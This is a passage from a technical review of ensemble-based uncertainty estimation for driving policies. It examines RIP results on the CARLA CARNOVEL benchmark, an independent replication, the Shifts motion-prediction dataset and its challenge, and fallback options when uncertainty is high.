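| Single DIM | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Best-case RIP | 7.9 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean RIP | 7.9 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Worst-case RIP | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

(The heading in the original table scales the infraction figures by 10⁻³, but the paper's text treats them as plain infractions per kilometre. Only the second reading is plausible, since 70 runs of about 100 m add up to just 7 km.)

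### How well the ensembles drove

Mean and worst-case RIP both had higher success rates than a single DIM in all four groups. Worst-case RIP was the best policy at roundabouts but still failed in 58 per cent of its runs there. Filos and colleagues summarise the improvement by citing a success rate of 97.5 per cent and 0.26 infractions per kilometre, which are the figures for mean RIP on hills, by far its best group. They also write that DIM and LbC score almost 0 per cent in roundabouts, but their table gives 20 per cent for DIM and 8 per cent for LbC's camera network.

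In the busy town, the LbC teacher did as well as RIP and had fewer infractions per kilometre than either variant. On the other three groups it completed hardly any runs. Having the exact positions of other vehicles evidently helps in traffic. But the teacher was also given the exact road layout and still completed no roundabout. Better perception alone would probably not have solved those routes, because a policy must also have learned what to do with an unfamiliar layout.

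On the abnormal turns, mean RIP completed more runs than DIM but had more infractions per kilometre (7.9 ± 5.7 against 5.6 ± 4.1). The error margins are wide, so the difference may be due to chance. If the rate is total infractions divided by total distance, DIM had about 42 infractions in 18 failed runs and mean RIP about 56 in 11. Mean RIP would then have had more infractions per failed run, perhaps because it drove on after its first mistake. If the rate is instead an average over runs, a few crashes close to the start would raise it sharply.

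Infractions per kilometre can also make a bad policy look good. The teacher had the lowest rate on the abnormal turns, 3.7, but completed only 3 per cent of its runs. It drove 217 m per run on average, while worst-case RIP, which nearly always arrived, drove only 102 m. The teacher must often have driven well past the point where it should have turned, and easy driving beyond a missed turn can lower the infraction rate by adding distance. Success rate is more informative here because it requires the car to arrive.

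### What the error bars measure

Filos and colleagues label the margins in their table as standard errors. For worst-case RIP at roundabouts, the table gives 42 ± 6.32 per cent. One trial covers five routes, so its success rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. Nine trials at 40 and one at 60 have a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 6.32. Mean RIP's 38 ± 6.32 fits nine trials at 40 and one at 20, and DIM's 20 ± 9.42 fits eight trials at 20, one at 0 and one at 40. The margins are therefore almost certainly standard deviations between trials, and the standard error of a ten-trial average would be about a third as large. (By the same arithmetic, the two LbC policies had five trials instead of ten.)

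This makes the results look more precise than they are. If every roundabout run had an independent 42 per cent chance of success, the trial scores would have a standard deviation of about 22 points, not 6. The simplest explanation is that worst-case RIP completed the same two routes almost every time and failed on the same three, while DIM usually completed one. If so, ten runs of the same route provide little more information than one, and worst-case RIP's advantage at roundabouts is one extra route out of five.

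The trials on abnormal turns varied about as much as chance would predict, so repeated runs give more information there. Worst-case RIP completed 61 of 70 runs and DIM completed 52. If the two policies were equally good and all runs independent, a gap this large would occur about once in 20 comparisons. The difference was clearer on hills, where mean RIP completed 39 of 40 runs and DIM completed 28, although these runs covered only four routes.

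Filos and colleagues changed the simulator's initial state between trials, but they do not describe repeating the training. Another ensemble trained on the same demonstrations might complete different routes. This matters most at roundabouts, where one route accounts for 20 percentage points.

### The best-case ensemble as a control

RIP uses several networks where a single DIM uses one, and it combines their scores cautiously. The best-case variant separates the effects of these two differences, because it also uses several networks but takes the highest score that any of them gives a trajectory.

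Over all four groups, DIM completed about 142 of 270 runs, best-case RIP 137, mean RIP 188 and worst-case RIP 186. Having several networks did not help by itself. Only the mean and worst-case operators, which penalise a low score from any member, improved on DIM. At roundabouts, the best-case ensemble did worse than a single network, with 3 successes in 50 runs against 10. One would expect this if the search finds trajectories that at least one member overrates.

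Tigas and colleagues found the same pattern in an open-loop test in an earlier workshop paper. They took scenes that CARLA's autopilot had driven through, set the autopilot's last position as the goal, and checked whether the planned trajectory left the road. At roundabouts, 68 per cent of a single model's plans left the road, as did 66 per cent of the optimistic ensemble's. The share fell to about 32 per cent when the ensemble used either the mean or the minimum.

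On ordinary streets in Town01, where the models had trained, 10.6 per cent of the single model's plans left the road, compared with 5.3 per cent for the mean and 9.1 per cent for the minimum. In Town05, which was new, the shares were 14.9, 6.8 and 12.0 per cent. The mean halved the errors even in Town01, where the members' estimates of what an expert would do should differ little. Part of its benefit may therefore come from cancelling the members' random errors, and not from detecting unfamiliar scenes. The paper prints an error margin equal to each figure, which must be a mistake, so the reliability of the smaller differences is hard to judge.

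CARNOVEL cannot distinguish these two explanations either. A useful additional control would be to train one network to reproduce the ensemble's average score. If it drove as well as mean RIP, the benefit would come from a better score, not from access to the members' disagreement while driving. The results for the mean and the minimum were also close, at 188 and 186 runs, which gives no sign that extra pessimism helps on unfamiliar roads.

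The value of the best-case control depends on whether the best-case and worst-case results are labelled correctly. The code listing in the researchers' blog post contains a sign error, and if the experiments had the same error, the two sets of results would be swapped. The workshop paper found the same ordering, but this does not show which code produced the 2020 table.

### Warnings four seconds before a crash

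To test whether uncertainty can predict failure, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method. They recorded each method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash, an interval based on studies of drivers' reaction times. At 36 km/h, a car travels 40 m in that time and can stop within 10 m by braking firmly at 5 m/s², so an alarm then could prevent many crashes.

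RIP's signal was u(y), the disagreement about the chosen plan, and DIM's was the plan's negative log-likelihood. The researchers concluded that only RIP's signal was useful, but they support this only with a plot. The text gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or value for the detection score, although that score was one of the benchmark's new measures.

The most important omission is the false-alarm rate. An alarm that went off in every unfamiliar scene would precede all 50 crashes, but it would also go off during the runs that RIP completed safely, which were nearly two thirds of all runs in the busy town. A false-alarm rate has to be measured on uneventful driving, and the description of the test mentions only scenes that ended in a crash.

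The test also changes both the number of networks and the type of signal at once. RIP has its own likelihood, the combined score of its plan, but Filos and colleagues do not report whether this fell before RIP's crashes. If it did, an ensemble would still be useful for warnings, but the case for measuring disagreement would be weaker. They could answer this by comparing both signals on the same set of crashes, using data they already had.

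The paper states that RIP's recovery score is higher than the baselines' but gives no number for this either. Even with a number, the score would be hard to interpret because it counts only scenes where the other methods failed. A policy that ignores uncertainty scores zero by construction, and a second copy of DIM that failed in different scenes would score above zero without being any better. Success rates on all the routes avoid this problem.

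### Forecasts on recorded traffic

In the same paper, Filos and colleagues tested RIP on nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. The models forecast a vehicle's trajectory without being given its goal. In Boston, DIM's forecast ended 8.22 m from the vehicle's true final position on average. Best-case RIP reduced this error to 7.92 m, mean RIP to 7.62 m and worst-case RIP to 7.45 m. In Singapore, the error was 8.91 m for DIM, 8.39 m for best-case RIP, 8.19 m for mean RIP and 8.09 m for worst-case RIP.

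Best-case RIP achieved about two fifths of the worst-case variant's improvement in Boston and over three fifths in Singapore. Even an optimistic ensemble was therefore better than one network on ordinary recorded scenes, though not on CARNOVEL's roads. There were 2,073 scenes in Boston and 1,189 in Singapore, so these differences are more certain than those from a handful of simulated routes.

The comparison with other research is less clear than the paper suggests. For three published methods, it lists the same errors for both cities, so these are probably single scores for the whole test set. One of them, CoverNet, had an average error of 2.41 m for the best of five trajectories. Worst-case RIP had a lower error in Boston (2.28 m) but a higher one in Singapore (2.66 m).

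These results do not measure performance under distribution shift. The organisers of the nuScenes challenge had already split the scenes into training and test sets, so Filos and colleagues could not hold out a city or a type of road. The test was also open-loop.

### A better score without an ensemble

In *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2022) used CARNOVEL to test a planner that has no ensemble and does not estimate model uncertainty. It completed 80 per cent of runs on roundabouts, 100 per cent on hills, 76 per cent in the busy town and 83 per cent on abnormal turns. Worst-case RIP did better only on abnormal turns, where it completed 87 per cent.

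The planner uses a camera, the car's speed and the waypoints of the route. It fits a smooth curve through the waypoints and describes each possible goal by its distance along the curve and its offset to the side. A controller with a simple model of the car's motion works out the steering and acceleration to reach the goal. Describing goals this way probably explains much of the success at roundabouts. The waypoints already bend around the island, so a goal 20 m along the curve with no offset is on the road whatever the road's shape, and the network does not have to detect the roundabout to find it.

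The result weakens one argument for RIP, because most of the roundabout failures could be avoided without measuring disagreement between models. But the waypoint-based planner is affected by errors in its waypoints, and it has no built-in signal that it has reached the limits of its training. It also committed more infractions in the busy town, at 5.5 per kilometre compared with 3.2 for worst-case RIP.

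Francis and colleagues probably copied their figures for RIP rather than reproducing them independently, because the figures, including the margins, match those of worst-case RIP from 2020 to the second decimal place in the two groups with abnormal turns and busy traffic. They used CARLA 0.9.6, the version for which the researchers at Oxford wrote OATomobile. They warn that results from earlier versions are not comparable because 0.9.6 changed rendering and pedestrian behaviour. Anyone who wanted to repeat CARNOVEL on a newer simulator would similarly have to run every baseline again. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, OATomobile's code last changed in July 2023.

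### An independent run of RIP

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) ran RIP themselves in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, and it did worse than a single DIM. They built on OATomobile, collected demonstrations from the same scripted autopilot in Town01, and tested each method on 100 tasks in Town01 and 100 in Town02. Their tests focus more on other traffic than on unusual roads. A task failed through "collision" if the car hit another car, and through "inertia" if it stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

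| Method | Town01: inertia | Town01: collision | Town01: total | Town02: inertia | Town02: collision | Town02: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 65% | 30% | 44% | 74% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 77% | 43% | 40% | 83% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 20% | 7% | 31% | 38% |

In both towns, RIP failed more often than a car that followed DIM's path at constant speed and ignored all traffic. In the unfamiliar Town02, RIP crashed slightly less often than DIM but stood still more often, as a more cautious planner might. Caution does not explain the result in Town01, where RIP stood still about as often as DIM and crashed more. With 100 tasks per town, the gaps of 12 and 9 points between RIP and DIM could be partly chance, but there is no sign of an advantage for RIP.

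These failure rates are hard to reconcile with earlier tests. Filos and colleagues reported that DIM, trained in Town01 and tested in Town02, had almost 100 per cent success on the CARLA Challenge, an earlier benchmark. Here it failed in 74 per cent of tasks in Town02. The amount of training data, traffic density or implementation may have differed. Samsami and colleagues also do not specify which aggregation operator they used for RIP, and they were comparing it with their own method. Their experiment supports the claim that RIP's advantage depends on the set-up more than the claim that ensembles make driving worse.

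It also illustrates a kind of error that an ensemble cannot easily correct. In recordings of good driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later. A network can learn from this that a stationary car should stay still, instead of learning to respond to a red light or a car in front. All the members train on demonstrations with this pattern, so they are likely to learn the same rule and agree. In DIM, the constant-velocity rule strengthens this tendency, because a car that has not moved has a predicted displacement of zero unless the network corrects it.

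The Causal Imitative Model keeps DIM's path but uses a separate network to set the speed. That network compresses an image of the surrounding vehicles into 128 variables and uses only the two that help predict the expert's future speed, both of which turned out to describe the traffic immediately around the car. With this change, Samsami and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 20 per cent in Town01 and 38 per cent in Town02. For inertia and collisions, removing a cause of error helped far more than combining several networks that shared it.

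### Closed-loop tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent closed-loop studies in CARLA cover more towns and more kinds of disturbance, but they measure uncertainty from sources other than disagreement among separately trained driving policies.

*DriveMind* (October 2026) uses Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes across Town01 to Town15 with varied weather and traffic. Its system keeps several weighted hypotheses about the scene and computes the entropy of the weights. This entropy describes one system's interpretation of the scene, so it would stay low if that system put nearly all the weight on a wrong hypothesis.

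Bench2Drive covers a range of towns, but it tests a policy on unfamiliar roads only in towns where the policy was not trained. The benchmark breaks down its scores by skill, such as merging, overtaking and emergency braking, rather than by whether a town was new to the policy. Its routes are also only about 150 m long. A car at 36 km/h finishes one in 15 seconds, so small errors have little time to build up. The runs in CARNOVEL were of similar length, so neither benchmark shows how often an ensemble would need help on a journey of several kilometres.

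Wintel and colleagues tested a single diffusion planner in closed-loop driving, using a safety rule based on the spread of 128 trajectories from the planner. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) tested agents with noisy or faulty sensors. Its agents use a world model, a network that predicts the next sensor readings, and treat a large gap between prediction and observation as a warning. Good results with faulty sensors do not establish that the agents can handle new road shapes.

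Some reports of simple behavioural cloning still lack a systematic test on new roads. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a small policy trained on about 3.3 hours of autopilot driving. The policy drove for hours without a collision on both training and held-out routes, but with no other traffic. The paper leaves controlled tests in unseen towns, with several random seeds and counts of collisions per kilometre, to future work.

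*DriveTTO* (Rao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to RIP. It uses two separately trained scorers and was also run in closed loop. This tests the cautious combination of scores, but not whether the scorers' disagreement could predict a crash four seconds ahead.

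## Prediction tests in new cities and weather

In 2021, Malinin and colleagues tested ensembles on recordings from real streets rather than in a simulator, with training scenes from one city and shifted test scenes from others. The ensembles predicted where other vehicles would go over the next five seconds, and the recordings showed where the vehicles went. Because the ensembles did not drive, the test covers how robust imitative planning (RIP) scores trajectories and measures uncertainty, but not how it steers towards a goal or handles its own mistakes.

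### The Shifts recordings

The vehicle part of the Shifts dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes, or 1,667 hours, which Yandex's self-driving cars recorded in six places. The first five seconds of each scene are available as input. The networks must predict the last five, which are stored as 25 positions 0.2 seconds apart. The baseline networks use only part of the input, because their overhead map shows the traffic only at the moment the prediction begins.

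| Set | Familiar scenes (Moscow, dry) | Shifted scenes | Source of the shifted scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 388,406 | 0 | – |
| Development | 27,036 | 9,569 | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin |
| Evaluation | 26,865 | 9,939 | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor |

The training scenes contain about 5.6 million prediction requests with a complete recorded future. Malinin and colleagues left out any vehicle that disappeared from view during the five seconds to be predicted. Researchers use the development set to compare designs and the evaluation set for the final result.

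The shifted scenes include rain, sleet and snow, but Yandex's scene counts imply that at most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted evaluation scenes, or 21 per cent, have any precipitation. The benchmark also leaves out wet and snowy scenes from Moscow, so it cannot separate the effect of new weather from that of a new city. Every scene has a weather tag, so researchers could divide the data differently to test the two effects separately. Snow would change the baseline networks' input only through its effect on traffic, since their map shows lanes and road users but not the road surface.

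Yandex deliberately included more scenes in which its own prediction system had made mistakes, so the familiar scenes are probably harder than ordinary Moscow traffic. But many of the vehicles are easy to predict. In the 50,000 scenes from which the evaluation set comes, 433,576 vehicles are tagged "stationary" and 413,920 "move forward", while only 56,453 are tagged "move left" or "move right".

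### Scoring a car that could go either way

Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over the 25 steps. RIP returns five trajectories per request, each with its own ADE. One way to combine the five errors is to take the smallest, which gives better scores to varied sets of predictions without using their confidences. Another is to sum them, weighting each by its trajectory's confidence.

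At junctions, confidence-weighted error can favor predictions midway between the exits over predictions at the exits themselves. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up near either of two exits, at +10 m and −10 m along a line, with a scatter of 1 m. A model that predicts both exits with a confidence of 0.5 each has one prediction about 0.8 m from the car and another about 20 m away, so its expected error is 10.4 m. A model that puts both predictions at zero, where no car goes, has a lower expected error of 10.0 m.

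Malinin and colleagues use the same example but give errors of 201.5 for the exits and 101.5 for the middle, which appear to be squared distances. Squaring makes the middle look far better than the exits, whereas with ordinary distances its error is only 0.4 m lower. A larger problem arises when one exit is more likely than the other. If 60 per cent of cars take the exit at +10 m, a model that predicts only that exit has an expected error of 8.5 m, while a model that gives both exits their correct probabilities has an error of 10.0 m. Each trajectory adds its own distance to the total regardless of which exits the others cover, so including the second exit does not improve the score.

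The corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL) avoids this. It puts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m around each predicted position and measures how probable the recorded trajectory is under the weighted mixture of predictions. Once the constants cancel, this is

cNLL = −log Σ_d c_d exp( −½ Σₜ ‖sₜ − sₜ*‖² )

Here c_d is the confidence in trajectory d, sₜ is its position at step t, and sₜ* is the recorded position. A trajectory far from the recorded one adds almost nothing to the sum, so predicting an exit the car did not take raises the cNLL only through the confidence assigned to that exit. In the example with equally likely exits, the model that predicts both has an expected cNLL of 1.2, and the model that predicts the middle has an expected cNLL of 50.5.

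The disadvantage of cNLL is its sensitivity to large errors. A single trajectory that is 1 m off at every step has a cNLL of 12.5, and one that is 10 m off has a cNLL of 1,250, so one 10 m miss counts as much as a hundred 1 m misses. Because its standard deviation is fixed, cNLL also doesn't measure how widely the model spreads its density. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) criticise it for this in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*.

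### Retention curves

A retention curve plots the average error over all requests as researchers replace predictions with the recorded trajectories in order of decreasing U. The area under the curve is small if the most uncertain predictions are also the wrong ones.

Suppose four requests have errors of 10, 4, 2 and 0. The table gives the average error after each replacement.

| Order | None replaced | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
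|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error first | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random, on average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Smallest error first | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.0 |

A random order always gives an area equal to half the average error, so a model can also reduce the area by predicting better. If all four errors were half as large, a random order would give an area of 1.0, the same as a perfect order does here. Dividing the area by the average error removes most of this effect and gives a random order a value of 0.5.

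Malinin and colleagues describe the curve as a model of a system that consults a person in difficult situations. This is an idealisation, especially for predicting other vehicles, because no remote operator knows what another driver is about to do. The curve also gives every request equal weight, so a 5 m error about a car on the far side of a junction counts as much as one about a car that is about to cut in front.

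### BC against DIM

Malinin and colleagues compared behavioural cloning (BC) with the Deep Imitative Model (DIM), using one, three or five networks. They also repeated each test with dropout switched on during prediction. The table gives their evaluation results with the mean as the aggregation operator. The retention areas use cNLL as the error and combine familiar and shifted scenes.

| Member | K | cNLL, familiar | cNLL, shifted | Retention area | Area ÷ average cNLL |
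|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1 | 60.2 | 98.8 | 12.91 | 0.19 |
| BC | 3 | 55.9 | 90.5 | 10.73 | 0.17 |
| BC | 5 | 57.8 | 95.0 | 10.57 | 0.16 |
| BC with dropout | 1 | 56.6 | 86.3 | 10.22 | 0.16 |
| BC with dropout | 3 | 54.1 | 86.9 | 9.99 | 0.16 |
| BC with dropout | 5 | 56.9 | 93.3 | 10.41 | 0.16 |
| DIM | 1 | 50.5 | 76.0 | 14.32 | 0.26 |
| DIM | 3 | 49.1 | 76.1 | 14.42 | 0.26 |
| DIM | 5 | 51.2 | 78.9 | 15.16 | 0.27 |
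| DIM with dropout | 1 | 49.9 | 75.3 | 14.00 | 0.25 |
| DIM with dropout | 3 | 48.7 | 74.7 | 14.40 | 0.27 |
| DIM with dropout | 5 | 50.5 | 79.3 | 15.19 | 0.27 |

Every model did worse in the new cities. For five BC networks without dropout, cNLL was 64 per cent higher than in Moscow, and the confidence-weighted error rose by 26 per cent, from 1.03 m to 1.30 m.

DIM predicted better than BC by cNLL, but BC's uncertainty estimates were better at identifying its own errors. With five networks, BC had the higher average cNLL but a much smaller retention area. Part of this difference may come from the measure. If a few enormous errors make up most of a model's total, replacing the predictions for those requests removes most of the area. BC could therefore benefit from having more extreme errors that are easy to recognise. When Malinin and colleagues instead used confidence-weighted error, which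 does not square distances, BC's advantage was much smaller: the area divided by the average error was 0.24 for five BC networks and 0.28 for five DIM networks.

Another measure ignores the size of errors and counts a prediction as acceptable if its cNLL is at most 25, which corresponds to an error of about 1 m in each coordinate at every step. It uses F1, which combines precision and recall, to test how well U separates acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones. Averaged over all thresholds, F1 was 65.1 per cent for the BC ensemble and 63.5 per cent for DIM, so this measure also slightly favours BC.

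A larger ensemble helped BC on most measures, but its effect on DIM was mixed. Five DIM networks had a lower confidence-weighted error in the new cities than one (1.75 m compared with 1.88 m), but their cNLL and retention area were higher. The way RIP selects trajectories might explain this, because five networks propose 50 candidates instead of ten and RIP still keeps only five. With more candidates, all five it keeps are more likely to belong to the same popular manoeuvre, which lowers the weighted error but leaves the other exit uncovered. Malinin and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to do by having each of the five networks propose two trajectories instead of ten.

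BC also had a better cNLL with three networks than with five, although its retention area was slightly larger with three. These reversals are hard to interpret because the vehicle results have no error margins. The researchers do not report retraining the ensembles with new seeds, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

The dropout results weaken the case for training several networks. A single BC network with dropout had a retention area of 10.22, compared with 10.57 for five ordinary networks. The best result, 9.39, came from three BC networks with dropout and the operator that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. But that more cautious operator did not always help. With three BC networks without dropout, it increased the area from 10.73 to 12.38. On damaged nuScenes scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues found that dropout ensembles did better for the predictor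 PGP, separately trained ones did better for LAformer, and both did equally well for LaPred.

### The 2021 challenge

A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, was based on the dataset. The organisers ranked entries by their retention area, with cNLL as the error. *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the final results, which the table shows with the ratio added.

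| Place | Retention area | Average cNLL | Area ÷ average cNLL | Weighted ADE | Best-of-five ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (SBteam) | 2.57 | 15.7 | 0.16 | 1.85 m | 0.53 m |
| Second | 2.62 | 15.6 | 0.17 | 1.33 m | 0.50 m |
| Third | 8.64 | 61.9 | 0.14 | 1.02 m | 0.80 m |
| Baseline (five BC networks) | 10.57 | 65.1 | 0.16 | 1.08 m | 0.82 m |

The top two entries had areas about three quarters smaller than the baseline's, and neither used an ensemble. Almost all of their advantage came from better predictions. Relative to their own errors, they ranked requests no better than the baseline did. Even if the winner had sorted its requests at random, its area would have been about 7.8, still better than the third-place entry's.

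Both leading networks output several trajectories with a confidence for each, and were trained with a mixture of Gaussians with a fixed spread, much like the mixture in cNLL. RIP's members instead learn a density and draw samples from it, which does not ensure that the five highest-scoring samples cover different exits. The winner had the highest weighted error in the table and the second-lowest best-of-five error, as one would expect if its trajectories covered several exits and those toward exits the car did not take raised its weighted error.

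Tseng and colleagues kept RIP, with BC members and the worst-case operator. They changed the image network, added an attention layer, and added a term to the training loss for the squared distance from the recorded trajectory. This gave the lowest weighted error of the four, but cNLL improved by only 5 per cent. A squared-distance loss favours the average of the possible outcomes, so the added term may have made two exits harder to represent. They describe the ensemble as robust, but they did not test one network against several in their comparison of designs, so the ensemble's contribution is unknown.

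Wiederer and colleagues' single network later achieved a retention area of 2.21, with an average cNLL of 11.95. In the new cities its cNLL was 14.7, compared with 95.0 for five BC networks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because this network received five seconds of recorded movement and the BC baseline received a snapshot. It does show how much a better predictor can improve accuracy under shift without an ensemble.

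### New cities barely raise the uncertainty score

Malinin and colleagues also tested whether they could use U to detect scenes from a new city. As in their weather test, they measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC), which is how often a random shifted example has a higher U than a random familiar one. Chance is 50 per cent. On the evaluation data, with the mean as operator, ensembles without dropout scored between 50.9 and 52.1 per cent, and single networks scored 51.8 and 52.8 per cent. The highest score in any configuration was 54.5 per cent, for five BC networks with dropout and the more cautious operator. On the development data, one configuration scored 46.7 per cent, meaning that it tended to give familiar examples slightly higher uncertainty than shifted ones.

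With a ROC-AUC of 52 per cent, U is of little use as an alarm. If U were normally distributed with the same spread for familiar and shifted requests, an alarm that flagged 10 per cent of the familiar requests would flag only about 11 per cent of the shifted ones.

The second-place entry shows how easily a correlation between uncertainty and error can be mistaken for shift detection. In *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) conclude that their model can detect out-of-distribution examples, those unlike the training data. Their evidence is a plot in which uncertainty rises with cNLL on the development data. On the challenge's leaderboard, which Wiederer and colleagues consulted in 2023, the entry's ROC-AUC was 54.0 per cent and the winner's was 53.1, where chance is 50. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*,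 a 2025 survey, nevertheless says that the method detects out-of-distribution scenes.

Wiederer and colleagues compared several uncertainty scores on one trained network, so differences in predictor quality can't explain differences in the scores' results. The areas under the retention curves here are calculated from confidence-weighted error.

| Score | ROC-AUC for shift | Retention area |
|---|---|---|
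| Random order | 50.0% | 0.536 |
| Likelihood under the network's own output | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Gaussian-process variance | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Learned estimate of the error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Rarity of the scene's internal features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Perfect order by true error | – | 0.190 |

The learned estimate of the error came close to the ideal retention area but hardly detected the shift. The rarity score, which measures how unusual the network's internal description of a scene is compared with the training scenes, detected the shift better but ranked errors much worse. No score did both well, so Wiederer and colleagues recommend using a separate score for each task.

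A rough calculation shows why a good measure of error can be a poor detector of shifted requests. This network's weighted error was 20 per cent higher in the new cities, but errors vary far more than that from one vehicle to the next. Suppose the errors follow a log-normal distribution wide enough to produce the ideal area of 0.190, and the new cities increase every error by 20 per cent. Then even a score equal to the true error would rank a shifted request above a familiar one only 54 per cent of the time. U can therefore have a ROC-AUC near 50 per cent and still be a useful guide to error, as the retention curves indicate it is.

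Even the score designed to detect novelty did not do so reliably. Its ROC-AUC rose to 59.3 per cent when Wiederer and colleagues trained the network with a fixed spread. But if the scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, an alarm set to go off for 10 per cent of familiar requests would still catch only about 17 per cent of shifted ones. The result also slightly favours the detector, because Wiederer and colleagues chose one of its settings by its performance on shifted development scenes. Malinin and colleagues had intended the shift labels for analysis, not for building models.

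Malinin and colleagues suggested that detection was weak because data uncertainty was high in all the scenes, but they did not test this. Wiederer and colleagues detected the shift somewhat better with a score that is not designed to predict the error, which supports part of this explanation. Their experiments did not use ensembles, so they provide no evidence about disagreement between ensemble members.

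Another possible explanation, also untested, is that the input hides the shift. The overhead map removes the appearance of buildings, signs and snow, and most streets in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor may look much like some street in Moscow once they are reduced to lanes and rectangles. The translation part of the Shifts dataset gives some reason to think that the data contributes to the problem as well as the score. Malinin and colleagues used a closely related score, the average negative log-likelihood of five candidate translations, to separate informal Reddit posts from news text. An ensemble of three networks reached a ROC-AUC of 80.1 per cent, and a single network reached 79.2 per cent. The shift may be easier to detect in this text because slang and spelling mistakes are visible in every sentence, while some traffic scenes may show no sign of being from a new city.

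### Why the crash warnings do not settle the matter

The Shifts result does not contradict the finding by Filos and colleagues that their score, u(y), gave useful crash warnings in CARLA, because the Shifts result concerns a different score, U. The score u(y) is zero whenever the ensemble members agree, whereas U also rises when the members agree that a manoeuvre is unpredictable.

The shift also differed from the one in CARLA, where no demonstration showed how to drive around a roundabout. Drivers in Ann Arbor still mostly follow lanes, wait in queues and turn at junctions, as drivers in Moscow do. The baselines' errors rose in the new cities, but their predictions were not generally useless.

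In CARLA, the researchers wanted to detect crashes by the policy itself four seconds ahead. ROC-AUC on Shifts measures whether U is higher for requests from another city, including requests the ensemble predicted accurately. An alarm about a new city doesn't help a vehicle if its predictions there are accurate. The retention curve is closer to crash detection in this respect, because high uncertainty improves it only where the prediction is wrong.

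A direct comparison would require u(y) on the Shifts scenes. Malinin and colleagues do not report it, but researchers could calculate it from RIP's existing scores without further training. They could then measure how well u(y) detects the new cities and ranks the errors, and compare both results with those for U on the same predictions. Until someone does this, the claim that disagreement can detect a new city depends on tests with other data.

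### Later tests

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) proposes a gradient-based method for detecting shift in trajectory prediction. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, tested prediction across locations in nuScenes. Their system, SHIFT (unrelated to the Shifts dataset), combines a Gaussian process with prior knowledge of traffic rules. They report lower errors and better calibration than earlier methods, particularly at junctions. In a well-calibrated model, outcomes given a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time. Better calibration in a new place is valuable, but it is not enough by itself for a vehicle to detect that the place is new.

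In *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) trained the Shifts baselines with an added loss term that penalises confident predictions with large errors and uncertain predictions with small ones. For a single BC network, the correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.48 to 0.57. The next table gives their results for BC, measured by confidence-weighted error.

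| Training | K | Weighted ADE | Retention area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1.48 m | 0.416 |
| Standard | 3 | 1.42 m | 0.384 |
| With the added term | 1 | 1.46 m | 0.330 |
| With the added term | 3 | 1.30 m | 0.308 |

The added term reduced the retention area by 21 per cent, while adding two networks reduced it by 8 per cent. Using both worked best, so an ensemble still helped after the researchers had trained its members to recognise their own errors, though most of the improvement came from the training. Training with the term requires recorded outcomes, so a network learns which familiar situations it tends to get wrong. It is less clear whether this carries over to entirely new situations, although the retention area for the shifted scenes did fall, from 0.323 with three standard networks to 0.271 with three that used the added term.

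Those shifted scenes were probably the milder ones, from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, because the familiar and shifted results combine in the proportions of the development set rather than the evaluation set. The standard single BC network's weighted error was only 3 per cent higher there than in Moscow. Tseng and colleagues, who also compared designs on the development set, found a lower error for their BC baseline on the shifted scenes (1.52 m) than on the familiar ones (1.63 m). Prediction is therefore not necessarily harder in a new location, and a detector that flagged every request from one would raise many unnecessary alarms.

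The absolute errors of Kose and colleagues are not comparable with those of Malinin and colleagues, whose single BC network had a weighted error of 1.11 m on the development set. But their results bear on the contrast between BC and DIM, because their two standard networks performed almost identically, with weighted errors of 1.48 m and 1.47 m and retention areas of 0.416 and 0.411. They report using teacher forcing for both, whereas Malinin and colleagues trained BC on its own samples. If that explains why the two studies differ, BC's uncertainty predicts its errors better because of how BC was trained, and a similar change might give DIM the same advantage.

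## What the vehicle does when uncertainty is high

A disagreement score can prevent a crash only if the vehicle does something safer once the score passes a threshold. The vehicle can ask a person to drive, hand over to a simpler planner, or slow down and perhaps stop. Filos and colleagues suggest returning control to the driver or to a safe default policy, but they tested only a version of RIP that asks an expert for a trajectory and then learns from it.

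### What each fallback assumes

Asking the driver to take over assumes that there is enough time. If an alarm goes off four seconds before the car would hit a fixed obstacle, and the car can brake at 5 m/s², the driver has three seconds to react at 36 km/h. At 108 km/h the driver has only one second, because the obstacle is 120 m away and braking takes 90 m. A driver who has been letting the car drive must also look up and understand the scene in that time.

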